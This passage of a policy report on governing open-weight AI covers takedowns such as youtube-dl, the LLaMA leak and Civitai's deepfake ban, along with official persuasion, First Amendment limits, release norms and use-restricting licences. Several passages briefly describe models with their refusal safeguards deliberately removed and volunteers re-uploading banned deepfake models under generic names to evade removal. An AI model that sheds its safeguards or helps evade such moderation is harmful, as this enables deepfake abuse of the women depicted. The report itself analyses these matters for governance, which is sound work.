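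Stronger duties would also give more power to a few companies. Microsoft owns GitHub and sells AI products that compete with some of the projects GitHub hosts, which could worry developers even if Microsoft never abuses its position. Small hosts may stop serving countries with strict rules. Civitai blocked visitors from Britain in July 2025, saying that it could not afford to comply with the country's Online Safety Act. Rules that only large platforms can afford to follow would make open AI depend on even fewer hosts.

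Checking models by hand would also take a lot of labour. Spending one hour on each of Hugging Face's two million models would occupy about 1,100 reviewers for a year, and new uploads would keep arriving. Automated tests take less labour but make mistakes. Suppose 5,000 of the models are unlawful, and a test catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 4,750 unlawful models and 19,950 lawful ones, so about four out of five flags would be wrong.

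A host could limit the work by reviewing only popular models. A small number of models account for nearly all downloads, so eleven people could review the models behind most downloads in a year by spending an hour on each of the top 20,000. This would suit a duty concerned with dangerous general capabilities, since a flaw in a popular model affects many users and derivatives. It would do little for a woman whose former partner uploads a model of her face, which may harm her after a single download. A quick response to her notice would help her more than any amount of testing.

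## What happens after a platform removes a project

Responding quickly to a notice helps only if the file stays down or at least becomes harder to find. There seems to be no proper before-and-after study of how removing a model changes its use. The evidence consists of a few well-documented episodes, counts of files and downloads, and research on piracy.

### How copies survive

Developers who work on a GitHub project usually have a complete copy on their own computers, including the history of changes, and any of them can put the project back online within minutes. Many users also make forks on GitHub, which stay up after a copyright notice unless the notice covers them too.

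Anyone who runs an open-weight model at home has the weights and can upload them again under another name. They can also share them by torrent, where users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Larger files are somewhat harder to share because they take longer to download. Over a 100-megabit connection, a 100-megabyte add-on for an image generator takes eight seconds, while a 600-gigabyte language model takes more than 13 hours.

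A removed project can also remain available on a rival platform. Many Chinese developers publish on both Hugging Face and ModelScope, a similar platform that the Chinese company Alibaba launched in 2022. Removal from a US platform doesn't affect the copy on ModelScope.

### youtube-dl

On 23 October 2020 GitHub took down youtube-dl, a program for saving online videos, after the American recording industry complained. More than 72,000 users had bookmarked the project, making it one of the 40 most starred on the site, according to Vumetric's *Angry YouTube-dl users flood GitHub with new repos after takedown* (2020). TorrentFreak (2020) reported that within days people had posted hundreds of new forks and copies, many of them on GitHub. One copy appeared in GitHub's own public archive of copyright notices. The project's website still offered the program, and a commenter on Slashdot's *'youtube-dl'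 Downloading Software Removed From GitHub By RIAA Takedown Notice* copied the maintainers' announcement that only GitHub was down.

GitHub restored youtube-dl in mid-November, as The Next Web's *GitHub restores popular YouTube downloader three weeks after its takedown* (2020) reported. By then the maintainers had replaced the tests that used commercial songs. The record companies later sued the German firm that hosted youtube-dl's website, and in 2023 a Hamburg court ordered the firm to take the site down, but the code stayed on GitHub.

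There are counts of the stars and the hundreds of copies, but nobody measured how many people used the program before, during and after the removal. Protesters who already had the program probably made most of the copies. The greater danger was to maintenance, because YouTube changes its site often and a downloader stops working if nobody updates it. Hundreds of copies are of little use unless developers agree on where to send their fixes, and three weeks was too short to show whether they would have done so. Lawful users had reason to worry, including the human rights groups that use youtube-dl to preserve videos of abuses. Three of these groups welcomed its return in WITNESS's *Archivists’ Victory over Overbroad Copyright Claim* (2020).

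### LLaMA

Model weights need no such upkeep. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March someone posted a torrent of all four sizes of the model, about 220 gigabytes, on the forum 4chan. Another user proposed adding the link to the instructions in Meta's GitHub repository, saying this would save the company bandwidth. Meta could send notices to platforms that hosted copies, but the torrent had no central host to notify.

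A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which could run the smaller versions of the model on an ordinary laptop. Other developers soon shared fine-tuned versions. Some published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, so users had to get the originals elsewhere. In July Meta released Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its licence, which left little reason to look for the leaked model.

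The dates are certain, but we can only guess how many people obtained the leaked weights. Derivative models are poor evidence, because some of their developers had received the weights from Meta. The restrictions still seem to have mattered after the leak. That spring two open projects, RedPajama and OpenLLaMA, set out to reproduce LLaMA's training data and the model itself under permissive terms. They would have had much less reason to do this expensive work if everyone had felt free to use the leaked copy, and companies with lawyers were presumably the most reluctant to use it.

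### Deepfake models before and after Civitai's ban

The Civitai case comes closest to a measurement, because researchers had recorded what was on the site before it banned models of real people in May 2025. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity" for *Deepfakes on Demand*, the Oxford count of deepfake models. They found 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads between the site's launch in November 2022 and the end of 2024. Some of the subjects were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

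They also labelled by hand 15,349 variants of two families of image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, excluding those with very few downloads. Of the labelled variants, 2,081 imitated an identifiable person. Civitai hosted 1,884 of these and Hugging Face hosted 197. Women made up 96 per cent of the people imitated.

The large count depends on uploaders' tags, and the study could not include models that people share privately. The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they do not know how realistic or sexual the results would be. One person may download hundreds of models, and one download can produce any number of images, so the 14.9 million downloads do not show how many people used the models or how many deepfakes they made. The data also end before the ban, so they provide a baseline but do not show the effect of removal.

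Civitai had already tried a narrower rule. Its users can post "bounties", or paid requests for a model or an image. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025 and found 323 that asked for the likeness of a real person. Civitai prohibited such requests in August 2024, which may have made them rarer, but they continued. The site was also supposed to attach a notice to these requests limiting them to non-sexual images, but 10 of the 24 sexually explicit requests lacked the notice.

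The May 2025 ban was much broader. In January 2025, Wagner and Cetinic counted 33,804 add-ons for imitating real people, about 15 per cent of all add-ons on the site (*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, 2025). 404 Media reported that Civitai then deleted at least 50,000 such add-ons. New uploads, which averaged almost 2,400 a month in late 2024, may explain much of the difference.

Volunteers had begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord earlier in May, and they stepped up their work when Civitai announced the ban and gave uploaders a short grace period. They shared a program that copied models to Hugging Face in batches. 404 Media compared Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models with the volunteers' archive website and traced more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. The uploaders had given the copies generic names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for an actress's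 name would not find them. But a visitor to the archive website could enter a model's old name, old link or file fingerprint and get a link to the new copy.

At least 5,000 of the deleted models, or 10 per cent, came back. The true share is probably higher, because the reporter could find only copies that the archive listed, and only on one platform. If the volunteers saved popular models first, those 5,000 could also account for much more than a tenth of the demand. In the formula for a lever's effect, the share that does not reappear was therefore at most 0.9 in this case, but its exact value is unknown.

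Hugging Face could have done more about the copies. In July 2025 Transformer found that a few accounts had uploaded much of the material. When its reporters sent links, Hugging Face removed some of the models but left the accounts open. The company could also have checked its files against the fingerprints of the deleted ones, as visitors to the archive did. Volunteers could evade this check by altering each file slightly, but they would then have to update their index too.

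A later version of *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) added searches from May 2026, a year after the ban. Terms often associated with sexual deepfakes still returned over 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face. The researchers acknowledge that this figure is weak evidence, because many of the terms are also common in the names of models that don't imitate anyone.

### How concentrated downloads are

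Downloads on Hugging Face are concentrated in a small share of its models. Longpre and colleagues took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks up to August 2025. Many models appeared in more than one week, so the sample contained only 2,875, about 0.15 per cent of the 1.88 million on the site, but they accounted for 49.6 per cent of all downloads. The data exclude models that had already disappeared from the site, so they can't show what happened to demand for those.

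The use of open video generators is also concentrated. Kamachee and colleagues compared ten popular families and found that one, Alibaba's Wan 2.x, accounted for 62 per cent of the search results for sexually explicit models on Civitai and an archive of the site. Search results are a crude measure, and explicit content doesn't always depict a real person, but a decision by one developer or host can still affect a large share of what people make.

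Downloads of deepfake add-ons, by contrast, are spread across many models. In Hawkins and colleagues' data, the hundred most popular had 1.43 million downloads, less than 10 per cent of the total. A moderator who reviewed only those hundred would miss most downloads, because users want models of thousands of different women. Uploads are more concentrated. Of 2,804 accounts, 1,397 had shared a single model each, while the other half had shared 96 per cent of the models, including 975 from one account. Closing the busiest accounts would remove far more models than deleting popular files one by one, at least until their owners opened new accounts.

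Concentration makes removal more effective against casual users because they depend on the popular host to find models. They search for a name, browse the host's trending models or follow a link from a tutorial, and none of these works after a removal. The number of surviving copies hardly matters to determined users, because they know what to look for and whom to ask, and they need only one copy.

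The best evidence for this comes from piracy. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Smith, which concluded that removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, even though determined users could still find the pirated files. They think removal may work similarly against deepfakes because many of the people who make them are teenagers with little technical skill. The comparison is imperfect because someone who wants a sexual image of a classmate has no lawful substitute to buy, as a film pirate does, and may either give up or keep looking.

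### Stopping access, adding friction and showing disapproval

Whether a removal worked depends on what the platform hoped to achieve. If the aim was to stop all access, the removals of youtube-dl, LLaMA and the Civitai models all failed. A platform has a better chance of stopping access if it acts before publication. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on either site made for photorealistic images of minors. But they note that such material usually circulates in more private places, which their study did not cover.

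The evidence better supports removal as a way of adding friction. After the ban, someone looking for a model of a particular actress had to learn that an archive existed, find its website and follow a link to a file with a meaningless name. When Civitai announced the ban, 404 Media predicted in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that it would hamper the makers of such images "at least temporarily". The prediction was reasonable, but no study has counted the images people made before and after the ban.

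Friction also does little if people can switch to a different tool. The European watchdog AI Forensics found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Someone with such a tool and a photograph of a woman does not need a model of that woman, so deleting 50,000 models of particular women would make less difference than one might expect from the number.

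A platform may also remove a project to show that it disapproves. This can backfire, as when developers rallied to youtube-dl after its removal and Civitai's announcement sped up the archiving effort. A removal may still show newcomers and cautious companies that an activity is unacceptable, and Kamachee and colleagues argue that moderation keeps harmful uses from becoming normal. This is plausible, but it rests more on reasoning than on measurement. The message is also much weaker if the platform doesn't enforce its own rules, as with the deepfake models on Hugging Face.

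### The hobbyist and the Chinese company

Suppose Hugging Face removes a hobbyist's model that no longer refuses any request. If only a few people have downloaded it, it may be gone for good, because nobody will bother to upload it again. If it was popular, other users have probably repackaged it already.

In either case there are many alternatives. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with their safeguards deliberately removed. Hundreds of them derive from gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025. These figures count uploads, some of which are probably near-duplicates, and don't measure how many people use the models or for what.

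Removing one model changes almost nothing when so many are available. To have much effect, Hugging Face would have to act against the whole category. It could find many of the models by searching for the labels that advertise them, but uploaders would then drop the labels, as the Civitai archivists dropped the actresses' names. The models would then be harder to find, both for casual users and for researchers who study them.

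Removing the Chinese company's near-frontier model from Hugging Face would inconvenience developers who download it there, because they would have to get it elsewhere. Most casual users might notice nothing, since they reach a model of that size through an app or a commercial service. Switching sources can be easy for developers. For example, changing one setting in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, makes it download from ModelScope instead. Companies that already had the weights would keep them, and repackaged versions would stay on Hugging Face unless the platform also traced and removed them.

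The removal would matter more for the company's next model. The company would lose its place in the search results and popularity lists that most foreign developers use, and some American firms would be unwilling to download software from a Chinese site. The number of such firms is unknown because no large American platform appears to have removed a leading Chinese model.

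## Official persuasion and where it becomes coercion

Officials can ask a platform to drop a model or a developer to hold one back. Economists call this moral suasion, an attempt by an authority to change behaviour by appeal, warning or request, without a legal order. Burns (1965), an economist who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, traced the practice to the Church's calls for just prices when it held secular power. Most of what economists know about it comes from cases in which central banks and presidents asked firms to act against their short-term interest.

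### Lessons from banks and steel

In February 1929 the Federal Reserve Board warned its member banks against lending for stock speculation. Time's *Federal Reserve v. Speculation* reported that the Board, "without taking any radical measures", had scared Wall Street into selling. The effect soon wore off. In March Charles Mitchell, the head of National City Bank, publicly offered $25 million in new loans to the market, and share prices reached a new high in September.

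President Kennedy had more success in April 1962, after U.S. Steel and other companies raised prices by about $6 a ton. He called the increases a "wholly unjustifiable and irresponsible defiance of the public interest" at a press conference, according to the JFK Library's transcript, *News Conference 30, April 11, 1962* (1962). Two days later Bethlehem Steel, the second-largest producer, cancelled its increase, and U.S. Steel followed within hours, according to Papers Past's *Steel Inquiry After Price Retreat*. Realtime1960s' *President Brought Multi-Faceted Pressure to Bear on Steel Industry Titans* (1962) recounts that, besides criticizing the companies publicly, the government opened grand jury proceedings and threatened to give its orders to companies that had not raised prices.

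The best measurement of official persuasion comes from the European debt crisis. Ongena, Popov and Van Horen (2019), in *The Invisible Hand*, found that when a struggling government had to replace a lot of maturing debt in a given month, domestic banks were considerably more likely than foreign banks to buy more of its bonds. The researchers could not explain the difference by regulation or by the banks' appetite for risk or profit. Small banks, weak banks and banks that had received state support were the most susceptible.

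Appeals to conscience alone seem to have a weaker effect. In the experiments in *Do the Right Thing*, participants chose how much to contribute. Those who read a moral argument for contributing gave significantly more than those who received plain advice or no message, but the increase did not last.

In 1966 the economist J. T. Romans argued that official persuasion works when firms expect to be worse off refusing than complying. This is most likely when there are few firms, the authority can see what they do, and it has a credible threat in reserve. The Bank of England could persuade five large banks because it would notice at once if one refused. The Federal Reserve dealt with thousands of banks, so it needed legal controls.

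### How well open AI fits the conditions

The four imaginary projects meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Project | Few people to persuade | Conduct visible before release | Credible threat in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist's derivative model | No, there are many thousands like it | No | Almost none while the author is anonymous |
| Training library | Yes, two employers and the maintainers | Yes, proposed changes are public | Yes, against the US employers |
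| Chinese near-frontier model | Yes, a handful of companies | Mostly not | Weak, unless the company needs foreign customers |
| University's fully open model | Yes | Partly, through grant reports | Yes, the loss of future grants |

Only a few developers make the most capable open-weight models, but an American official could not easily summon them because most of these models are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

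Visibility is a problem mainly before release. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can examine them, but the company can no longer withdraw them, whereas steel companies could cancel a price rise after three days. An official who wants to influence a release therefore has to intervene while only the company knows what the model can do and which tests it has skipped.

Competition weakens persuasion further. A developer that delays a model for a month at a government's request may lose users to a rival that received no request or ignored one.

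### Requests, agreements, threats and norms

Suppose an official wants a company to test a new model for hacking ability before publishing the weights. If the official asks, and the company can refuse without being punished, that is moral suasion. If the two sides write down what each will do, they have a voluntary agreement. The US government had testing agreements of this kind with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI by May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). If the official says the company will lose a federal contract unless it runs the test, that is a threat. If the company runs the test because other developers would otherwise think badly of it, it is following a norm among developers, which doesn't require an official's involvement.

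In practice, persuasion and coercion overlap. A polite request can feel like a threat when it comes from a department that is also deciding on the company's export licence.

### The senators' letter to Meta

On 6 June 2023, three months after LLaMA's weights leaked, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg. They were the senior Democrat and Republican on the U.S. Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. They praised open source as a resource for science and for finding vulnerabilities, but accused Meta of releasing LLaMA with minimal protections. They pointed out that LLaMA would write a note asking for money while posing as someone's son, whereas ChatGPT refused.

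The senators gave Meta nine days to answer nine questions. They asked, for instance, whether it had a policy on when to keep a model from the public, and whether it had considered running the model on its own servers and giving researchers access there. They did not order anything or explicitly threaten a penalty, but they mentioned that Meta was under a consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission.

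Some people still saw the Senate letter to Meta as a threat. The R Street Institute's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* quotes Adam Thierer, a critic of technology regulation, who called the letter a "nasty gram" and an example of the "politics of intimidation".

If the letter was intimidation, it did not work very well. A week later, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* relayed a report that Meta wanted to let businesses use the next version. Meta did do more safety work on Llama 2 than on its predecessor, training the chat version to refuse harmful requests and having more than 350 people try to make it misbehave. The letter may have encouraged some of this, but Meta had started training Llama 2 in January, before the leak, and would have needed a better-behaved model for business customers anyway.

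### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments persuaded sixteen companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more signed later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define when a model's severe risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep them below that level. If the company could not keep them below it, the company was not to develop or deploy the model. The commitments included no penalty for breaking them.

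The evaluation group METR counted twelve published frameworks in 2025, so three-fifths of the signatories had kept this promise. The record was worse among companies known mainly for open-weight models. Meta and Nvidia had published frameworks, but Mistral, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and the Chinese companies Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax were not on METR's list. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had not signed.

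Meta's framework restricts the release of any model that would significantly help someone cause one of the listed catastrophes, such as a biological attack. Only a small research team is to have access to the model until Meta has reduced the risk.

The timing of the frameworks is fairly good evidence that the commitments caused some of them. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published frameworks or drafts in February 2025, the month of the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the commitments cannot explain those.

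It is much harder to show that the frameworks changed what companies released. OpenAI used its framework to assess gpt-oss before publishing the weights, but that framework was older than the commitments. California law has required the largest developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, so recent frameworks are weak evidence of what persuasion achieves.

### The White House framework of August 2026

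President Trump ordered a voluntary system for reviewing powerful models on 2 June 2026. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that an earlier draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Trump postponed that draft after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks objected, and the final order allows 30 days. The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or preclearance. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, with the help of a classified benchmark of hacking ability.

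Officials showed the finished framework to selected companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either criterion. It excludes open models and includes a clause that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the companies the framework might later cover open models.

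The framework therefore omits the releases for which early review matters most, possibly because officials did not want to strengthen the large closed developers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who thought the administration feared "a closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition.

In the same article, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, because it relies on cooperation before release. An unnamed source said that American companies take part to stay on good terms with the government, and added, "China doesn't care about that." That is slightly overstated, since Chinese developers that earn fees from American hosts could lose that income, but they would still have little reason to give the NSA an unreleased model. The other American measures against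 Chinese models do not depend on the developers' cooperation.

Being exempt may not help American open developers much either. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) reported fears that customers would prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. Nvidia's staff took part in the meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). But in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, Gold (2026) noted that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions.

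The framework did affect closed developers. Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that OpenAI had delayed its newest models while officials finished the text.

But persuasion may not be why companies volunteered. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off two models. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions against individual companies, with few published standards. Any company deciding whether to volunteer would have had Anthropic's experience in mind. A law firm writing on Mondaq expected participation to be "closer to de facto mandatory in practice". Open developers faced no such choice, and there is no sign that the framework changed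 how they release models.

### What American officials may say

The economists' advice to keep a threat in reserve conflicts with US constitutional law when the target is speech. Under the First Amendment, officials may criticise, argue and ask, but they may not threaten a third party with official punishment to suppress someone else's speech. Three Supreme Court cases define these limits.

*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books. The commission sent distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution for obscenity. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. One large distributor stopped selling the listed books, and four publishers sued. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that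 this was unconstitutional informal censorship. It let the publishers sue even though the commission had written only to distributors. An open-source AI developer might likewise be able to challenge officials' threats to a hosting platform.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court extended the same principle to businesses that publish nothing. Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association after a school shooting in Florida. The association alleged that she had also offered to be lenient about unrelated violations by the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. Vullo could condemn the association, but she could not use her power over insurers to punish its advocacy. In 2025 an appeals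 court nevertheless ruled that she was immune from the claim for damages.

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard such pressure is to prove. Two states and five social media users sued, alleging that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The court held, by six votes to three, that they had no standing to seek an injunction. The platforms had begun moderating such posts before much of the contact with officials and had often used their own judgement. The plaintiffs therefore could not link particular removals to particular officials or show that the same thing was likely to happen again. The court did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms.

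Courts consider an official's tone and powers, how the recipient understood the message, and whether it mentioned bad consequences. The cases suggest roughly the following for open-source AI.

| What the official does | Likely legal view |
|---|---|
| Tells Hugging Face that a model breaks the site's own rules and asks for a review | Lawful request |
| Calls a release reckless in public and promises to propose a law | Lawful criticism |
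| Accurately warns GitHub that a file is illegal and that prosecutors may act | Usually lawful |
| Offers Microsoft a gentler antitrust investigation if GitHub deletes a project whose message the official dislikes | Unlawful coercion |
| Threatens an employer's licence unless it fires an engineer for publicly defending open release | Unlawful coercion |

The deleted project in the table is an easier case than a model would be, because courts have not decided whether model weights are speech. If weights are not speech, officials could press a host to remove a dangerous model without violating the First Amendment, though they would still have to act within their legal powers. A Chinese company operating abroad cannot claim First Amendment rights, but its American host and users can. The amendment also does not bind a payment company that drops a website by its own choice, so Civitai would have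 had a constitutional complaint only if officials had been behind the pressure.

*Murthy* would be a serious obstacle for most developers. If Hugging Face removed a model after a call from an official, it could usually cite one of its own rules that the model had broken. The developer would then have to show that the call caused the removal, which is as hard to prove as the effect of the senators' letter on Meta.

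### Speed and accountability

The main advantage of persuasion is speed. The EU took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law, while the two senators wrote to Meta three months after the leak. An official can also ask about one worrying model without first defining dangerous models in general. If the worry proves unfounded, the official can drop the request, and the developer has lost a few weeks. This argument is particularly good for open weights, because a developer that waits can still publish later.

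Nobody can easily check what officials ask for. A company can usually challenge a licence refusal in court, but after a discouraging phone call it has no decision to appeal. In a September 2026 letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and another nonprofit, a coalition including progressive and free-market groups urged Trump to publish the White House framework. The coalition warned that sharing it only with the largest companies put smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage. Officials' defenders cite national security and say that the document is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted by Mitchell, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding "how the program works". The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto licensing system.

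Persuasion also affects people unequally, because a company that complies takes on a burden that a rival may avoid by refusing. As with the European banks, those who depend most on the government are probably the easiest to persuade. In open-source AI, these include university groups with public grants and companies with federal contracts. Such groups and companies tend to document their models well and have reputations to protect. A hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards under a pseudonym will probably never receive a request, and could ignore one without consequence.

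## Release norms, licences and documentation among open developers

A hobbyist who can safely ignore an official may still care what other developers think. Open projects have no central authority, but their members share norms, which are expectations that people follow partly because others will notice if they don't. A norm has force when most of the group expects the same conduct, members can see who departs from it, and somebody is willing to respond, for example by criticising them publicly, rejecting their contributions or ignoring their requests for help.

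Such sanctions hurt a developer who wants a job, a reputation or volunteers, but do little to someone who can return under a new username or join a group with different norms. Among people who share models modified not to refuse requests, for example, the most respected members may be those who are best at removing refusals.

Developers of open AI models have norms about what to release, what users may do with it and how to document it. These norms can conflict. Open-source developers have traditionally published their work and let anyone use it for any purpose, so a developer who holds back a model or forbids a use may be criticised for it.

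### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and spam. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) recounts how OpenAI then released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. Between releases, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and made agreements with four research institutions to study the larger versions. One of them, Cornell, examined how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people.

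Many researchers objected. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, describes a prevailing norm of openness in machine learning that the field's early leaders had deliberately created. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention and suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI".

Other developers copied OpenAI's restraint with GPT-2. The makers of GROVER, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, held back their largest version, partly because of OpenAI's argument. The startup AI21 Labs limited its public model to the size that others had already released. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, replicated the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Nobody could have stopped him, so his decision is good evidence that a norm can work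 without an enforcer. But a group at Brown University published its own replica in August, partly to show that replication was feasible. That one release was enough to make a full-sized model public about three months before OpenAI did.

It is much harder to say whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI monitored public forums and found talk of misuse, mostly from people with little technical skill, but no direct misuse. This could mean that the delay worked, or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous. Solaiman and colleagues also concede that they could not easily observe skilled groups such as state agencies. The value of waiting depended on how close other laboratories were to replicating the model, but OpenAI could not find this out for most efforts because researchers usually keep unpublished work private.

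Staging also fails if the weights leak. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked them 12 days later. Giving more outsiders early access improves the testing but raises the risk of a leak. Testers may also go easy on a developer who could cut off their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore suggests that a neutral board choose who gets early access.

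OpenAI went from delaying releases to withholding them. After GPT-2, it did not publish the weights of another large language model until gpt-oss in 2025. In the meantime it began selling access to its models, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it was withholding weights out of caution or commercial interest. Crootof had warned of this "pretext problem" in 2019. She thought developers should at least explain what a model can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can challenge weak reasons and refine the norm.

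### Whether the debate changed what developers publish

The survey of artificial general intelligence projects by Fitzgerald and colleagues offers a rough test of whether the debate on publication norms has changed practice. In 2020, 33 of 72 projects had open code, compared with 32 of 70 in 2017, or 46 per cent both times. Only one of the projects covered in both surveys had changed its practice on open code. The researchers conclude that the debate had not yet had a significant impact on the field.

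The survey could easily have missed a change, although that is a fair reading of its numbers. It counted a project as open if any of its code for general intelligence was online. A laboratory that published a small model and held back a large one would look the same as one that published everything. A project that had put its code online years earlier would still count as open even if it had since become more careful. The GPT-2 debate was also less than two years old at the time, and it took place mainly among deep-learning researchers, whom the survey barely covers.

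The number of projects that offered code only on request rose from three to five, but safety does not seem to have been the reason. Two of the five wanted to build a collaborative community, and a third, Cyc, used restricted access to attract customers.

### Shared guidance for open releases

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil society groups, has tried to write down what developers should expect of one another. Its first guidelines, in 2023, advised against openly releasing the most capable models, according to Stanford HAI's *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023). In April 2024 it held a workshop with GitHub on safeguards for open models. According to the Partnership's *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models*, a policy specialist from the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency gave the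 opening remarks, but the participants themselves discussed the safeguards.

*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) lists 15 measures and divides them among the developers who train a model, those who adapt it, the platforms that host it and the companies that build products with it. To reduce sexual deepfakes, for instance, the original developer can screen the training data, the host can remove models made to produce them, and an app can let victims report images. GitHub's *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* presents the list partly as a guide for policymakers, who it says often understand closed services better than such scattered collaborations.

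In November 2024, Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* turned these measures into a checklist for open releases. The checklist includes testing before release whether others could fine-tune a model for misuse, because developers have fewer remedies afterwards. The separate checklists for "paradigm-shifting" frontier models cover only restricted release and internal use. Hosts could review a model's documentation before accepting an upload, but the guidance acknowledges that this suits constantly changing projects poorly and might make the host a publisher.

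Developers face no penalty for ignoring the guidance, and nobody seems to have counted how many follow it. They can also show restraint without a checklist, as Moonshot did when it removed cyberattack material from a model's training data. A newer shared standard, the Model Documentation Form in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, supports legal documentation duties. Signatories use it to record a model's training data, capabilities, limitations and intended uses. Most open models are exempt from those duties, so for their developers the form is at most an example to follow.

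### Licences that forbid certain uses

Some developers use licences to restrict how their models are used. The best-known examples are the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. A typical one lets anyone copy, modify and share a model but forbids certain uses, such as exploiting children or giving medical advice. Anyone who shares the model or a derivative must impose the same restrictions. BigScience, an international research collaboration, released its language model BLOOM under such a licence in 2022. Meta's Llama licence has similar restrictions but is not a RAIL licence.

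These licences break a basic rule of open source. The Open Source Initiative's software definition bars licences from discriminating against any field of activity, and its AI definition requires freedom to use a system for any purpose. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil* (2022) quotes the Initiative's explanation: "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too." The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' rights over software, opposes even a ban on use for torture. It argues that such a ban would be unenforceable and that developers disagree about ethics. If one developer banned use in war and another banned use in meat production, someone who combined many components could hardly comply with every licence, and might turn to proprietary software.

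This objection is strong against licences that each developer writes alone, but weaker against a short standard list of banned uses that nearly everyone condemns. Supporters of "ethical source" licences also appeal to developers' own freedom to decide what their unpaid work helps people do.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports how common use restrictions were among the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026.

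| Terms | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, with no use policy that counts | 307 | 61.4% |
| Custom licence with use restrictions, including Llama's and the RAIL family | 89 | 17.8% |
| Google's Gemma models, with a separate use policy | 17 | 3.4% |
| Other licences | 12 | 2.4% |
| No explicit licence | 75 | 15.0% |

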